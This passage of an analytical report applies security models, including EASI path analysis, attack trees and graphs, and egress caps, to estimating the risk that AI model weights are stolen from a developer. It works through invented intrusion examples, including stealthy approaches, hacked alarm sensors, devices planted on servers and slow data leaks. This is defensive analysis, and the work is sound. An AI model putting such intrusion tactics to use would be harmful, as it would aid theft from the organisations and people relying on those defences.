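Once the diagram is complete, the analyst gives each crossing a detection probability and a delay, both of which depend on the intruder's tools. In illustrative figures from the IAEA's 2019 assessment methodology, getting through a standard metal door takes an average of three minutes with a cordless drill but 12 seconds with a pry bar. A vibration sensor on a fence detects half of the intruders who carry no equipment and a tenth of those with hand tools. Each set of numbers therefore applies to one kind of attacker, and an analyst covering several of RAND's operational capacities would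 have to fill in the diagram several times, ideally with results from tests on the site's own doors and sensors.

### How EASI calculates P_I

For each step along a path, EASI needs the probability of detection, P(D), and the mean and standard deviation of the delay. The analyst also supplies the mean and standard deviation of the guards' response time and the probability that an alarm reaches them, P(C).

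The IAEA defines the probability of detection, P(D), as the chance that a sensor detects the intruder multiplied by the chance that someone correctly assesses the alarm. If each is 0.95, P(D) is about 0.90.

Response time also has several parts. Byrum and colleagues give a made-up example in which staff take 53 seconds to assess an alarm and pass it on, and a patrol then takes 140 seconds to put on its equipment, reach its position and get ready. An analyst who counted only the patrol's travel time would greatly underestimate the response time.

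The calculation has three stages. First, EASI finds the chance that a given step produces an alarm that reaches the guards:

P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

Second, it finds the chance that guards who set off at that alarm arrive in time, written P(R|A). The analyst adds up the mean delays from the alarm to the end of the path and subtracts the mean response time. The result, μ, is the guards' average margin. The analyst then squares the standard deviations of those same delays and of the response time, adds the squares together and takes the square root, which gives σ, the uncertainty in the margin. If all the times are independent and follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), then:

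P(R|A) = Φ(μ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 0.5 when the average margin is zero, 0.84 when the average margin equals its uncertainty, and 0.98 when it is twice its uncertainty. For the calculator programs, Bennett and Sasser replaced Φ with e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ)), which differs from Φ by at most about 0.01.

Third, EASI adds up the ways in which the guards can succeed. They set off at the first alarm that reaches them, so each step counts only if all the earlier ones failed to raise an alarm:

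P_I = P(A₁) × P(R|A₁)
 + [1 − P(A₁)] × P(A₂) × P(R|A₂)
 + [1 − P(A₁)] × [1 − P(A₂)] × P(A₃) × P(R|A₃) + …

EASI places each sensor at the start of a step, so a sensor that goes off only once a door is open belongs to the step after the door. The formula does not count any delay before the first sensor.

### A worked example with 5-minute and 15-minute responses

In this invented example, an intruder climbs the data centre's fence, forces an emergency exit to enter the building, breaks into the data hall, removes drives from a rack and leaves. Each alarm has a 0.95 chance of reaching the guards, and one that doesn't reach them counts as no detection. All standard deviations are 30% of the means. Both figures are assumptions, not standard values. In the examples by Bennett and Sasser, the standard deviations of the delays range from 10% to about 29% of the means.

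The example uses response times of 5 and 15 minutes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes these limits from US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if secret material is accessible outside containers ("open storage"), and 15 if staff lock it in approved containers whenever the room is empty ("closed storage"). The 5-minute limit seems to fit a data hall better, because staff can't lock running servers in containers when they leave.

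The last two columns show the chance that guards arrive in time if the first alarm comes at that step.

| Step | Detection | Delay (seconds) | Delay left at start of step | Chance the first alarm comes here | In time, 5-minute response | In time, 15-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 10 | 460 | 0.475 | 0.92 | 0.058 |
| Building | 0.7 | 90 | 450 | 0.349 | 0.90 | 0.054 |
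| Data hall | 0.9 | 120 | 360 | 0.150 | 0.70 | 0.026 |
| Rack | 0.9 | 180 | 240 | 0.022 | 0.29 | 0.008 |
| Exit | 0.3 | 60 | 60 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

For the fence with a 5-minute response, the chance that an alarm is raised and gets through is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The intruder still needs 460 seconds, so the guards have an average margin of 160 seconds. The five delays have standard deviations of 3, 27, 36, 54 and 18 seconds, and the response time has one of 90 seconds. The squares of these six values add up to 13,374, so the standard deviation of the margin is about 116 seconds. Dividing 160 by 116 gives 1.38, so the chance that the guards arrive in time once the alarm gets through is Φ(1.38), or about 0.92.

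Multiplying the chance that the first alarm occurs at each step by the chance that responders then arrive in time, and adding the results, gives a P_I of about 0.86. With a 15-minute response, P_I is about 0.05.

At the site with the slower guards, P_I would be only 0.06 even if the fence detected every intruder and every alarm got through, because the entire theft takes less than eight minutes on average. Better sensors would therefore not be enough, and the developer would need faster guards or much longer delays. Tripling every delay would bring P_I back to 0.86, because P_I depends on the ratios between the times.

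Meeting the draft's response limits is therefore not enough to show that a site is secure. A site that meets the 15-minute limit could be well protected if its barriers hold for half an hour, but almost unprotected if they hold for eight minutes. The limits are maximums, while EASI uses mean times, so guards who usually respond faster than the limit requires would do better than these figures.

### The critical detection point

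If the times are fixed, the calculation is simpler. Snell and colleagues compare the delay remaining at each sensor with the response time. The critical detection point is the last sensor at which the remaining delay is longer than the response time. P_I is then the chance of at least one alarm at or before that point.

With a 5-minute response, the critical detection point in the invented example is the start of the data hall step, where the intruder still needs 360 seconds to finish. At the rack the intruder needs only 240 seconds, less than the 300 the guards take to arrive. The chance of an alarm by the data hall is 1 − (0.525 × 0.335 × 0.145), or 0.97. EASI gives a lower figure, 0.86, because it allows for the intruder being faster or the guards slower than average. If the standard deviations were 10% of the means instead of 30%, EASI would also give 0.97. An analyst who uses fixed times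 can overstate the protection when guards, on average, arrive only just in time.

The critical detection point helps to show where extra spending would do most good. These are EASI results for single changes to the same example, all with a 5-minute response:

| Change | P_I |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| Raise detection at the exit from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Add 180 seconds of delay at the fence | 0.90 |
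| Raise detection at the fence from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Add 180 seconds of delay at the rack | 0.97 |

The better exit sensor doesn't help because it goes off when the thief is a minute from escape. Extra delay at the fence helps only if the fence alarm has already sounded, which happens less than half the time. Extra delay at the rack helps more often because it comes after almost every alarm. A points-based audit could easily give all four improvements the same credit.

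Sandia's own example from 1978, a saboteur at a nuclear site, shows a similar effect. A camera outside the building has a 0.3 chance of detecting the intruder, and sensors on the locked outer door and a locked inner door each have a 0.97 chance. With guards four minutes away, Bennett and Sasser calculated a P_I of only 0.35. The saboteur needs just 3.6 more minutes after the first door sensor goes off, so the guards depend mainly on the camera. Raising the camera's detection chance to 0.8 increased P_I to 0.75. Keeping the original camera but cutting the response time to two minutes increased it to 0.91, because the first door sensor then gave enough warning.

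Their example of a theft reached 0.91 even with guards four minutes away, partly because the thief had to carry the material back out.

### The search for the weakest path

If the intruder in the invented example enters through the loading bay, where the chance of detection is 0.3 and the door takes 20 seconds to open, and everything else stays the same, P_I falls from 0.86 to 0.73. The IAEA judges a site by the path with the lowest P_I, so this data centre would score 0.73 or less, depending on the other 142 paths.

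Doubling the delay at the rack would raise that score because both paths pass through the rack. P_I would rise to 0.97 on the original path and 0.95 on the one through the loading bay. A stronger emergency exit would leave the score unchanged. Barriers close to the weights are therefore usually the safer investment, provided the alarm sounds before the intruder reaches those barriers.

Finding the weakest path by hand is slow. It may not be the quickest path, which might run past several good sensors, or the quietest, which might take so long that a single alarm gives guards enough time to respond. Sandia's first program for whole sites, the Safeguards Automated Facility Evaluation, turned a building's blueprints into a network and could search it for the path with the least time, the least detection, or the least detection early enough for a response. The third measure is the most relevant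 to theft. Chapman and colleagues explain that it finds the paths on which guards are least likely to confront the intruder.

Later tools let people who are not modelling experts run the search. The Analytical System and Software to Evaluate Safeguards and Security, which the US Energy Department first released in 1989, found the ten paths with the lowest P_I. Snell and colleagues report that security staff with no experience of simulation can learn tools like SAVI in a week.

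Judging a site by its weakest path assumes that the thief knows which path that is. This is too pessimistic for a burglar who has never seen the building, but reasonable for a state that has studied the site for years or recruited an employee, which is the kind of attacker SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. However, Byrum and colleagues point out that no tool can find a route through an underground passage if the analysts never received the plans for it.

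### Stopping the intruder after arrival

Guards who arrive in time may still lose. The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the chance that they stop the intruder once they are there, whether by force or by making the intruder give up. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the effectiveness of the whole system against that attack:

P_E = P_I × P_N

If the guards in the 5-minute example had a 0.8 chance of stopping the thief (P_N), P_E would be 0.86 × 0.8, or 0.69. If the guards were unarmed and faced a well-equipped team, P_N might be 0.3 and P_E only 0.26. A developer could then gain more from better-trained or better-armed guards than from any new alarm.

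EASI does not estimate P_N. Bennett and Sasser assumed a response strong enough to delay the intruder until more help arrived, and noted that means other than force could cause this delay. At a data centre, doors that lock the intruder inside might be enough.

Sandia originally estimated P_N with a formula based on each side's weapons, recent training, cover and reinforcements. After using this formula for several years, the Energy Department and most of its sites concluded that it was too simple for real battles. Around 1992 they began using military simulations, in which people controlled the guards and attackers on screen. The simulations were more realistic but slow, because each run of a ten-minute attack took at least ten minutes. P_N is also harder to test than a door or a sensor, because people in a mock battle know that nobody will shoot them.

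### Steps that fail together

EASI treats each alarm as an independent chance to alert the guards, which makes several mediocre sensors look very good in combination. In the invented example, the chance that no alarm reaches the guards is only 0.3%, but that figure assumes communication can fail at the fence and then work at the building door a few seconds later.

In reality, all the alarms might depend on the same control room or radio system. If that system has a 5% chance of being down for the whole attack, the chance that no alarm reaches the guards rises roughly 20-fold, to about 5%. P_I falls only from 0.86 to 0.83, because slow guards were already the bigger problem. On a site with very fast guards, the shared system would limit P_I to at most 0.95, however many sensors the developer added.

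An attacker can also cause such a failure deliberately. The IAEA advises sites to evaluate "blended" attacks, in which hackers tamper with the alarms or camera images before a physical break-in. A developer's security team might see false pictures of an empty corridor while someone forces the door. An insider could switch off several sensors at once, or walk past them with permission.

Delays can also be correlated. A team that opens the first door quickly probably has the skill and tools to open the others quickly. If all five delays in the example rose and fell together, P_I would be 0.79 with the same means and standard deviations. EASI treats the delays as independent, so slow steps tend to offset fast ones. It therefore tends to overestimate P_I when delays are correlated and the guards would, on average, arrive with time to spare.

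### Times that do not follow a bell curve

The distribution of times needed to break through a barrier is often lopsided. Most attempts might take two or three minutes, while a few take ten because a tool breaks, and some intruders never get through. A bell curve doesn't capture this pattern because it is symmetrical and doesn't account for attempts that never succeed.

Bennett and Sasser defended the use of a normal distribution with the standard argument that the sum of many independent times tends towards one, even if the individual times are not normally distributed. This argument is weaker for a path with five steps, particularly when one step accounts for much of the delay, as the rack does here. The error is probably small for a 5-minute response, where the result depends mostly on the middle of the curve. The probability of 0.05 for a 15-minute response depends on the far end of the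 curve, where the shape matters much more, so it is safer to read it as "very unlikely" than as exactly one chance in twenty.

Analysts can run thousands of simulated attacks, drawing the times in each at random from whatever distribution fits the evidence rather than assuming a bell curve. Byrum and colleagues describe a tool that does this using both test results and expert estimates, and that allows for the intruder failing a task outright.

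A single P_I also does not show uncertainty about the inputs. An analyst may not know, for example, whether a sensor's detection probability is 0.7 or 0.9. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *A Probabilistic Expression for Physical Protection Performance* describes an extension of EASI that Terao and Suzuki published in 2014. They gave the detection, communication and response probabilities ranges instead of single values, and ran 5,000 trials on an invented attack against a nuclear facility with ten barriers to produce a distribution of P_I. The distribution represents the uncertainty better than one figure, although it still depends on someone choosing sensible ranges.

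### Intruders who adapt

In EASI, the intruder follows a fixed list of steps with fixed average times. A real intruder might move quietly at first and then hurry after hearing an alarm or reaching the point where the guards can no longer arrive in time. In the invented example, if a careful intruder lowered the chances of detection at the fence, building and data hall to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, P_I would fall to 0.63, even with no change in the delays. Moving quietly would probably take longer, but extra time before the first alarm does not help the guards.

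Byrum and colleagues recommend that path-analysis tools let the analyst choose the point at which the intruder switches from avoiding detection to saving time. The analyst can also repeat the calculation for different tools and tactics and keep the lowest result. This covers an intruder who has planned well, but not one who improvises, splits the team in two or creates a diversion elsewhere on the site.

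Detailed scenarios handle these tactics better. In a tabletop exercise, experts play the guards and attackers on a map. This needs few resources, but a single attack can take hours, and the result is a judgement instead of a probability. Computer simulations can repeat an attack hundreds of times. Snell and colleagues compared five scenario methods, one tabletop and four computer-based, on an invented nuclear plant called Lone Pine. Two of the five drew delays and detection probabilities from a range, and the other three used fixed values. A three-dimensional simulation can therefore treat uncertainty more crudely than EASI, which can run on a pocket calculator.

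The most realistic check is a force-on-force exercise, in which one team attacks the actual site with simulated weapons while the site's guards defend it. It can reveal problems that a formula would not capture, such as tired guards and bad radio discipline. But these exercises are expensive, so sites can run only a few, and the results rarely support a precise probability. Safety rules also restrict what the attackers can do, and guards who know that an exercise is coming can prepare for it.

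These methods work best in sequence. The IAEA notes that a simple timeline may already show that guards cannot arrive in time, which makes a detailed simulation unnecessary. The example with a 15-minute response is such a case. A developer with a result of 0.05 should fix the delays or the response before paying for a mock battle. A result of 0.86 justifies moving to the next method, because linked failures, stealth or an overlooked door could lower it considerably.

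### Physical theft from AI developers

There appears to be no published EASI analysis of an AI developer. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, discusses detection, delay and response, but as defences for nuclear sites against people who might use AI to plan an attack. Developers may have done such analyses privately, and would have good reason to keep the results secret, because knowing the weakest path would help someone plan a break-in.

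The same mathematics can be applied to a site that holds model weights instead of nuclear material. To use it, a developer would need a complete plan of the site, tests of its barriers and sensors, and timed drills for its guards. The developer could publish the lowest P_I of any path and the class of attacker it assumed, without revealing which path that was, and have an outside auditor check the inputs.

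Deciding when the theft is complete would be harder. A nuclear thief succeeds by getting away with the material, but someone who leaves a data centre with a drive may have only part of the weights, or an encrypted copy that is useless without the key. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for systems that decrypt the weights only inside the AI chip, so a thief might have to attack the chip. In that case EASI would estimate the risk of losing hardware, which could be much higher than the risk of losing a usable model.

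EASI's result could be too optimistic if an intruder, instead of removing a drive, attaches a small device to a server and copies the weights later over a network. The intruder's task then ends at the rack, so the guards lose the minute that the escape would have given them to respond. If planting the device takes as long as removing the drives, P_I in the 5-minute example falls from 0.86 to 0.74. Guards who arrive too late could still stop the theft by searching the racks and finding the device before it has sent out the weights.

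## Sequence models of network intrusion and copying

A thief who copies weights over a network also has to get past a series of barriers before anyone stops them, so much of the method from physical security still applies. An intruder might take over an employee's laptop, move to a machine with more access, reach a system that holds the weights and send the file out. An analyst can treat each step like crossing a barrier in a building, and the security team like the guards.

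Delay helps only after detection on a network, as in a building, but more of the delay on a network comes before detection. An attacker who needs a new flaw in commercial software can look for one in their own copy, on their own computers. The search may take months, but the developer has no sensors there, so it gives the security team no extra time. The useful delay is the time the intruder spends inside the developer's systems after doing something that staff could notice.

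Mapping the paths an attacker could take is harder for a network than for a building. The invented data centre had 144 paths and a fixed layout. A company network may connect thousands of machines, each with its own software flaws, and engineers change it every day.

### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps until each is simple enough to estimate. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the idea to 1991, when Weiss adapted the fault trees that safety engineers use to analyse how a machine could fail. The attacker needs only one of the steps at an OR branch to work, but all of the steps at an AND branch.

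Here is a small invented tree for the theft of weights:

| Part of the attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network with a stolen password (0.3) OR through an unpatched flaw (0.2) | 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44 |
| Reach a system that holds the weights | 0.25 |
| Copy the file out before anyone intervenes | 0.5 |
| Whole theft (all three parts, joined by AND) | 0.44 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.055 |

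The analyst multiplies the chances of success for steps in series, and for alternatives in parallel multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one. Patching the flaw in this example would lower the chance of theft from 0.055 to about 0.038. Halving the chance of copying the file out would lower it to about 0.028, because both routes require that step.

The OR calculation assumes that the attacker tries both ways in. An attacker with time for only one would choose the stolen password, and the chance of theft would be 0.038 even with the flaw unpatched. This is like judging a building by its weakest path. An analyst therefore has to state whether a result describes a patient attacker who tries both ways or a hurried one who tries only the password.

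Both rules also assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. Kordy and colleagues note that an analyst can calculate an attack's cost or duration just by combining values from the bottom of the tree upwards, but that calculating probabilities requires either extra assumptions, such as independence, or a different method.

An attack graph presents the information in an attack tree as a map, where each point is a machine and each arrow is a flaw or stolen password that gets the attacker from one machine to the next. A route works like an AND branch, since every step on it has to succeed, and the set of routes to a target works like an OR branch, since any one of them is enough. The graph's advantage over a tree is that a program can generate it from a description of the network.

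### A 2026 attack graph of a water treatment plant

Miranda, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs*, applied the method to a security blueprint that the engineering company Siemens publishes for water treatment plants. Some of the researchers work at Siemens. Their program reads a file that lists the plant's devices and connections, and matches each device to known flaws listed in its maker's security advisories. It applies rules to determine what access an attacker needs to exploit each flaw and what access they gain from it. It then traces how an attacker could move from device to device.

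The program classified 3,558 flaws. An attacker could exploit 2,052 of them with no prior access, and 803 would give full control of the operating system. For 2,726 flaws, the rules could not determine what the attacker would gain, so the researchers assumed the attacker would gain nothing, which hides some real paths. They also did not account for flaws the plant's operators might already have patched, which adds paths that may not exist. These errors work in opposite directions, and the study does not show which is larger.

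The map was useful even before the researchers added probabilities, because it showed how far an attacker could get. With the blueprint's normal settings, an attacker who exploited the outer firewall could reach an intermediate zone but go no further. When the researchers introduced one wrong setting in the inner firewall, the attacker could reach the controllers that run the plant's equipment. Removing the flaw in the outer firewall closed every path from outside.

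To add probabilities, Miranda and colleagues used the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS uses data on past exploitation to estimate the chance that someone, somewhere, will exploit a known flaw in the next 30 days. The researchers took the scores from 27 October 2025, multiplied them along each path and combined the paths with the OR formula. These are some of the results:

| Target | Paths | Calculated chance of compromise |
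|---|---|---|
| SCALANCE M826-2, a gateway between zones | 15 | 0.99999 |
| Energy Manager Pro | 13 | 0.988 |
| S7-1512, a controller | 15 | 0.812 |
| TIM 1531 IRC, a communications module | 15 | 0.281 |
| Network management host | 13 | 0.017 |

The high figures come mostly from the independence assumption. Every path to Energy Manager Pro ends with the same flaw, which has an EPSS score of 0.333. Twelve of the 13 paths consist of that single exploit, launched from different devices. The formula treats each starting device as an independent chance of success, and 11 such chances at 0.333 are enough to produce 0.988. But if the exploit fails from one device, it will probably fail from the next. If it works either from every device or from none, the chance of compromise cannot be higher than 0.333.

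The same correction lowers the figure for the communications module from 0.281 to at most 0.041, which is the score of the flaw at the end of all its paths. Energy Manager Pro is still the more exposed of the two, so the results may help an operator decide what to patch first, but they are far too high to use as probabilities of a break-in.

EPSS is also a poor guide to targeted theft. It describes exploitation across the whole internet, while a developer needs to know whether a particular attacker could exploit a flaw on the developer's systems. A state that badly wanted the weights might use a flaw that few others exploit. Unreported flaws have no score. The researchers' program lets an analyst add hypothetical flaws, which is a sensible way to test a network against unknown weaknesses, but the analyst has to guess their probabilities.

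### Time-based models

The tree and the water plant calculation give a chance of success but do not show how long the defenders have to react. Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, added time to attack trees. Each step takes a random time, and the chance that the attacker has completed it by time t is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which the attacker succeeds, which an analyst can calculate from a single estimate. If a step has a 10% chance of success within 10 hours, λ is −ln(0.9)/10, or about 0.0105 per hour. The chance of success within 100 hours is then 65%.

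The defender's actions also take a random amount of time. To block a step, the defender must finish detecting it and then finish mitigating it. Kumar and colleagues tried the model on an attack tree for a malicious insider over 10 hours. Detection and mitigation made the insider take much longer to reach the goal, but the chance of success still rose towards 1 as time passed.

That result comes from the formula, which assumes that every step's chance of success approaches 1 as the attacker spends more time on it. This assumption may be reasonable for guessing passwords, but it doesn't describe a machine with no exploitable flaw or an intruder whom the defenders have permanently locked out.

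The formula also implies that an attacker who has worked on a step for a week is no closer to finishing it than at the start. This is plausible for a search that depends on luck but wrong for copying a file, because someone who has copied half of it needs only half the time to finish.

Da, Xu and Xu (2014), in *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems*, point out that researchers often assume attacks are independent and separated by random times of this kind. Attackers who adapt violate both assumptions, they note. In their model, attacks on a machine can become stronger and more frequent as the attacker takes over its neighbours. They calculate the "time to compromise", which is how long a machine stays secure. The mathematics is easiest when defences are very strong or very weak. Many real networks probably fall in between, where a reliable answer requires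 more information.

### Differences between a door and a software flaw

The average delay for a software barrier can be very misleading, because the barrier can hold up one intruder for a month and another for a few seconds, depending on whether they already know of a flaw. A steel door, by contrast, delays every burglar with the same tools by roughly the same time.

Suppose an intruder on an office laptop normally needs 30 days to reach the system that stores the weights, but 30% of intruders already know of a flaw that gets them there in an hour. The mean delay is 21 days. Suppose also that the security team cuts off each intruder's access after a random time that averages 10 days and follows the same kind of distribution as in Kumar's model. A calculation that uses only the mean delay gives the intruder a 12% chance of reaching the system before losing access. Treating the two groups separately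 gives 33%.

The delay can also drop sharply for every attacker at once when someone publishes a flaw, because they can all use it until the developer installs a fix. EASI, the formula for physical break-ins, does not account for this.

A network attacker also risks less by failing than a burglar, who may be caught and sent to prison. A hacker in another country can try again the next week with a different password. Repeated attempts raise the yearly chance of theft. Their number may well grow, since more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that AI is making sophisticated cyber capabilities cheaper, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

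Late detection is also less useful against copying than against burglary. Police might stop a burglar driving away with stolen drives, but nobody can take back a copied file. The analyst should therefore treat the path as complete when the last part of the file leaves the developer's network.

### The egress cap as a measurable delay

Most delays on a network path are guesses about an attacker's skill. An egress cap, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, creates a delay that an engineer can calculate:

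T = file size ÷ permitted rate

A hypothetical 2-terabyte weight file (16 trillion bits) would take about 27 minutes to copy out at 10 gigabits per second and 185 days at 1 megabit per second. An auditor can check the delay by sending a large dummy file through the bandwidth cap and timing it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression shortens these times, so a cautious analyst would use the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

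The cap also slows the developer's own traffic. One megabit per second allows about 11 gigabytes a day, or some 2.7 billion tokens of plain text at four bytes each. That is plenty for a research team but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If customers need 2 terabytes of output a day, the cap has to be at least 185 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could copy the file in a day, but customers would stop getting answers and somebody would notice. Copying the file with only 5% of the capacity would take 20 days.

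In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) argued that a developer might be able to work within a tight cap on uploads from its data centre, even for its best model. If a company expected to generate far more text than the model has parameters, it would probably do better to spend more on training a larger model, so the total output should be roughly similar in size to the weights. Most of the text a model processes is input, which never has to leave the data centre. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that limiting uploads would be a useful defence even if it didn't guarantee this. Greenblatt is not a security expert and described the estimates as a current guess.

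Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic because developers, particularly OpenAI, had started to release smaller models. An attacker needs only nine days to copy out a 100-gigabyte file at 1 megabit per second. Newer models also produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, but the developer can keep that text internal and send out only the answer, so the cap has to allow less traffic.

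In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place, among more than 100 other security controls. *Activating ASL3 protections* explained that the company's systems could block suspicious traffic after detecting unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make it very hard for an intruder to copy the weights before being detected. The announcement did not state the limits, so an outsider cannot calculate T. Anthropic also found that setting up the controls forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which improved its detection and response.

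The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies less on detection. It would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network that each occupy a single building, and use hardware to limit the traffic leaving them. This limit is meant to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. It works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and the draft calls for different controls where they are not. The draft suggests reducing the output by removing the model's reasoning or combining results before they leave the enclave.

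Each developer would choose a rate that makes copying infeasible within "acceptable time scales", and the Task Force lists the exact thresholds as an open question. Two developers could therefore both meet the requirement even if copying the weights would take 20 days at one and five years at the other. To compare them, an auditor would need the size of the weights, the permitted rate and a list of any routes that avoid the cap.

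### The race between copying and containment

How much protection a delay provides depends on how quickly the developer contains intruders. Suppose the security team never notices a share q of intrusions, and contains the rest after a random time with mean m. If containment times follow the exponential distribution used above, the chance that the thief finishes copying is:

P(theft) = q + (1 − q) × e^(−T/m)

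The first term covers the intruders whom nobody notices. The second covers those whom the team would eventually contain, multiplied by the chance that they finish first. With q = 0.1 and m = 10 days, the results for the 2-terabyte file are:

| Permitted rate | Copying time T | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 0.998 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.98 |
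| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 0.85 |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.24 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.10 |

These chances apply to an intruder who has already reached the weights, and the values of q and m are invented. Cutting the rate from 10 gigabits to 1 gigabit per second makes almost no difference, because copying still takes only 4.4 hours, far less than the team's average containment time of 10 days. The largest improvement comes from cutting the rate from 100 to 10 megabits per second, because copying then takes longer than the average containment time.

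At 1 megabit per second, the chance of theft has fallen to its minimum, q, because the 10% of intruders who go unnoticed still succeed, while those the team would eventually contain have only about a one in 100 million chance. Containing intruders in five days instead of 10 would not help at this rate, but halving q would halve the chance of theft, from 0.10 to 0.05. At 10 megabits per second, the faster containment would cut the chance of theft from 0.24 to 0.12, while halving q would cut it only to 0.20.

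A model without q can greatly understate the risk of theft. Brown and colleagues put the thief's chance of success at (1 − p)^T, where p is a fixed daily chance of detection and T is the number of days. When p is 9.5%, this equals e^(−T/10), the second part of the race formula with q set to zero. At 185 days, the chance is one in 100 million, the same as the race formula gives for noticed intruders. Even a q of 0.001 would make theft about 100,000 times as likely.

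The value of q is probably above zero. The SolarWinds hackers spent about 14 months in well-defended networks. A slow leak may also be harder to spot than a fast one. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a test for weights leaking through a model's responses raised alarms quickly in many cases but missed some very slow leaks within 250 responses. If a tighter cap forces thieves to leak more slowly, it could raise q while lengthening T.

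The floor can also fall over time. An intruder who would go unnoticed for a day might make a mistake within six months, or lose access when engineers replace a server. Copying the weights at 0.1 megabits per second would take five years, and newer models would have overtaken the stolen one by then. The best argument for the draft's approach is that a cap can protect against unnoticed intruders if T is longer than they can keep their access, or longer than the weights stay valuable.

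The chance of theft depends on how much containment times vary, as well as on their mean. If the team contained every noticed intruder after exactly 10 days, the chance of theft at 100 megabits per second would be 1 instead of 0.85, because every thief would finish copying within two days. At 10 megabits per second, it would be 0.10 instead of 0.24. A developer should therefore record both the average and the spread of its containment times.

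The formula also counts time only from when copying starts, but intruders usually spend some time in the network first, and the team may catch them then. If an intruder needed 20 days inside the network to reach the weights and could trigger an alarm throughout, the chance of theft at 10 gigabits per second would fall from 0.998 to 0.22. That is a large benefit for a developer that cannot impose a tight cap, but it disappears if the intruder already knows of a flaw that gives direct access to the storage system.

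### Paths that mix physical and network steps

Analysts often score physical and network security separately, and different teams usually manage them, but a thief can combine physical and network attacks. An attack tree can include both, since its steps can be any malicious actions. Kordy and colleagues note that different experts can work on different parts of the same tree.

In the earlier example of an invented data centre with guards five minutes away, the chance that the guards interrupt the thief, P_I, was 0.86. If a hacker first switches off the sensors on the building door and the data hall, but no others, P_I falls to 0.56.

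Suppose the hacker has a 30% chance of disabling those sensors. Averaging the two cases gives a P_I of 0.77. An analyst should use this average only if the thieves must commit to the break-in before they know whether the hacker has succeeded. If they can wait and send someone in only when the sensors are off, P_I is 0.56 for every break-in they attempt, and the average understates the danger.

Neither of the separate scores would reflect this path. The physical assessment uses detection rates from tests in which nobody had tampered with the sensors. The network assessment concentrates on the machines that hold weights, and the alarm server holds none. Averaging the two scores or taking the lower one would therefore miss the path too.

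Such paths show up only if the network map includes the locks, cameras and alarm systems. The water plant study included an equivalent, a computer that monitors the plant for anomalies. One path led to that computer, and its calculated chance of compromise was 0.000000. A physical security model that relies on an alarm server needs the same kind of estimate for that server, preferably one that also allows for unknown flaws and stolen passwords.

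An egress cap can itself create mixed paths. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires transfers too large for the cap to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who carries the 2-terabyte file for an hour moves data at an average of 4.4 gigabits per second, thousands of times faster than a 1-megabit-per-second cap allows. For these transfers, the developer depends on the courier, the vehicle and the encryption instead of the cap.

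The keys to those drives need separate protection because a typical 256-bit key passes through a cap of 1 megabit per second in less than a thousandth of a second. If one group steals an encrypted drive and another copies the key, the thieves have the model, even though the physical team could truthfully report the loss of an unreadable drive and the network team could report that no weights had left. The draft tries to prevent this by keeping the keys in dedicated hardware that the host computer cannot access.

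### Encryption as a delay

Breaking a good cipher by trying every key would take longer than anyone could wait. Analysts who therefore treat encryption as an endless delay are assuming that nobody will find a faster method.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but brought the move forward to the first half of 2027.

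An analyst who had estimated that the affected cryptography would delay an attacker by many years would now have to lower that estimate, even though the developer had changed nothing. Testing can reveal a worn fence or a slow guard before a theft, but it would not have revealed this weakness, because the encrypted link was working as designed.

An earlier result had suggested that such estimates could change. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

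The companies' December statement does not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the encryption around any developer's weights. But a thief could copy encrypted weights now and decrypt them later. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that attackers are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The developer cannot respond during this last delay, between theft and decryption, because the thief already has the file, and the delay protects the weights only if it lasts longer than they are worth having.

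An analyst can replace the assumed delay with a probability. Suppose a thief has a 24% chance of copying an encrypted file and no access to the key. If there is a 1% chance that someone breaks the encryption while the weights are still valuable, the chance of a usable theft is 0.24%. If there is a 20% chance, it is 4.8%. The analyst can report the result for several values, since there is no good way to measure how likely a mathematical discovery that breaks the encryption is.

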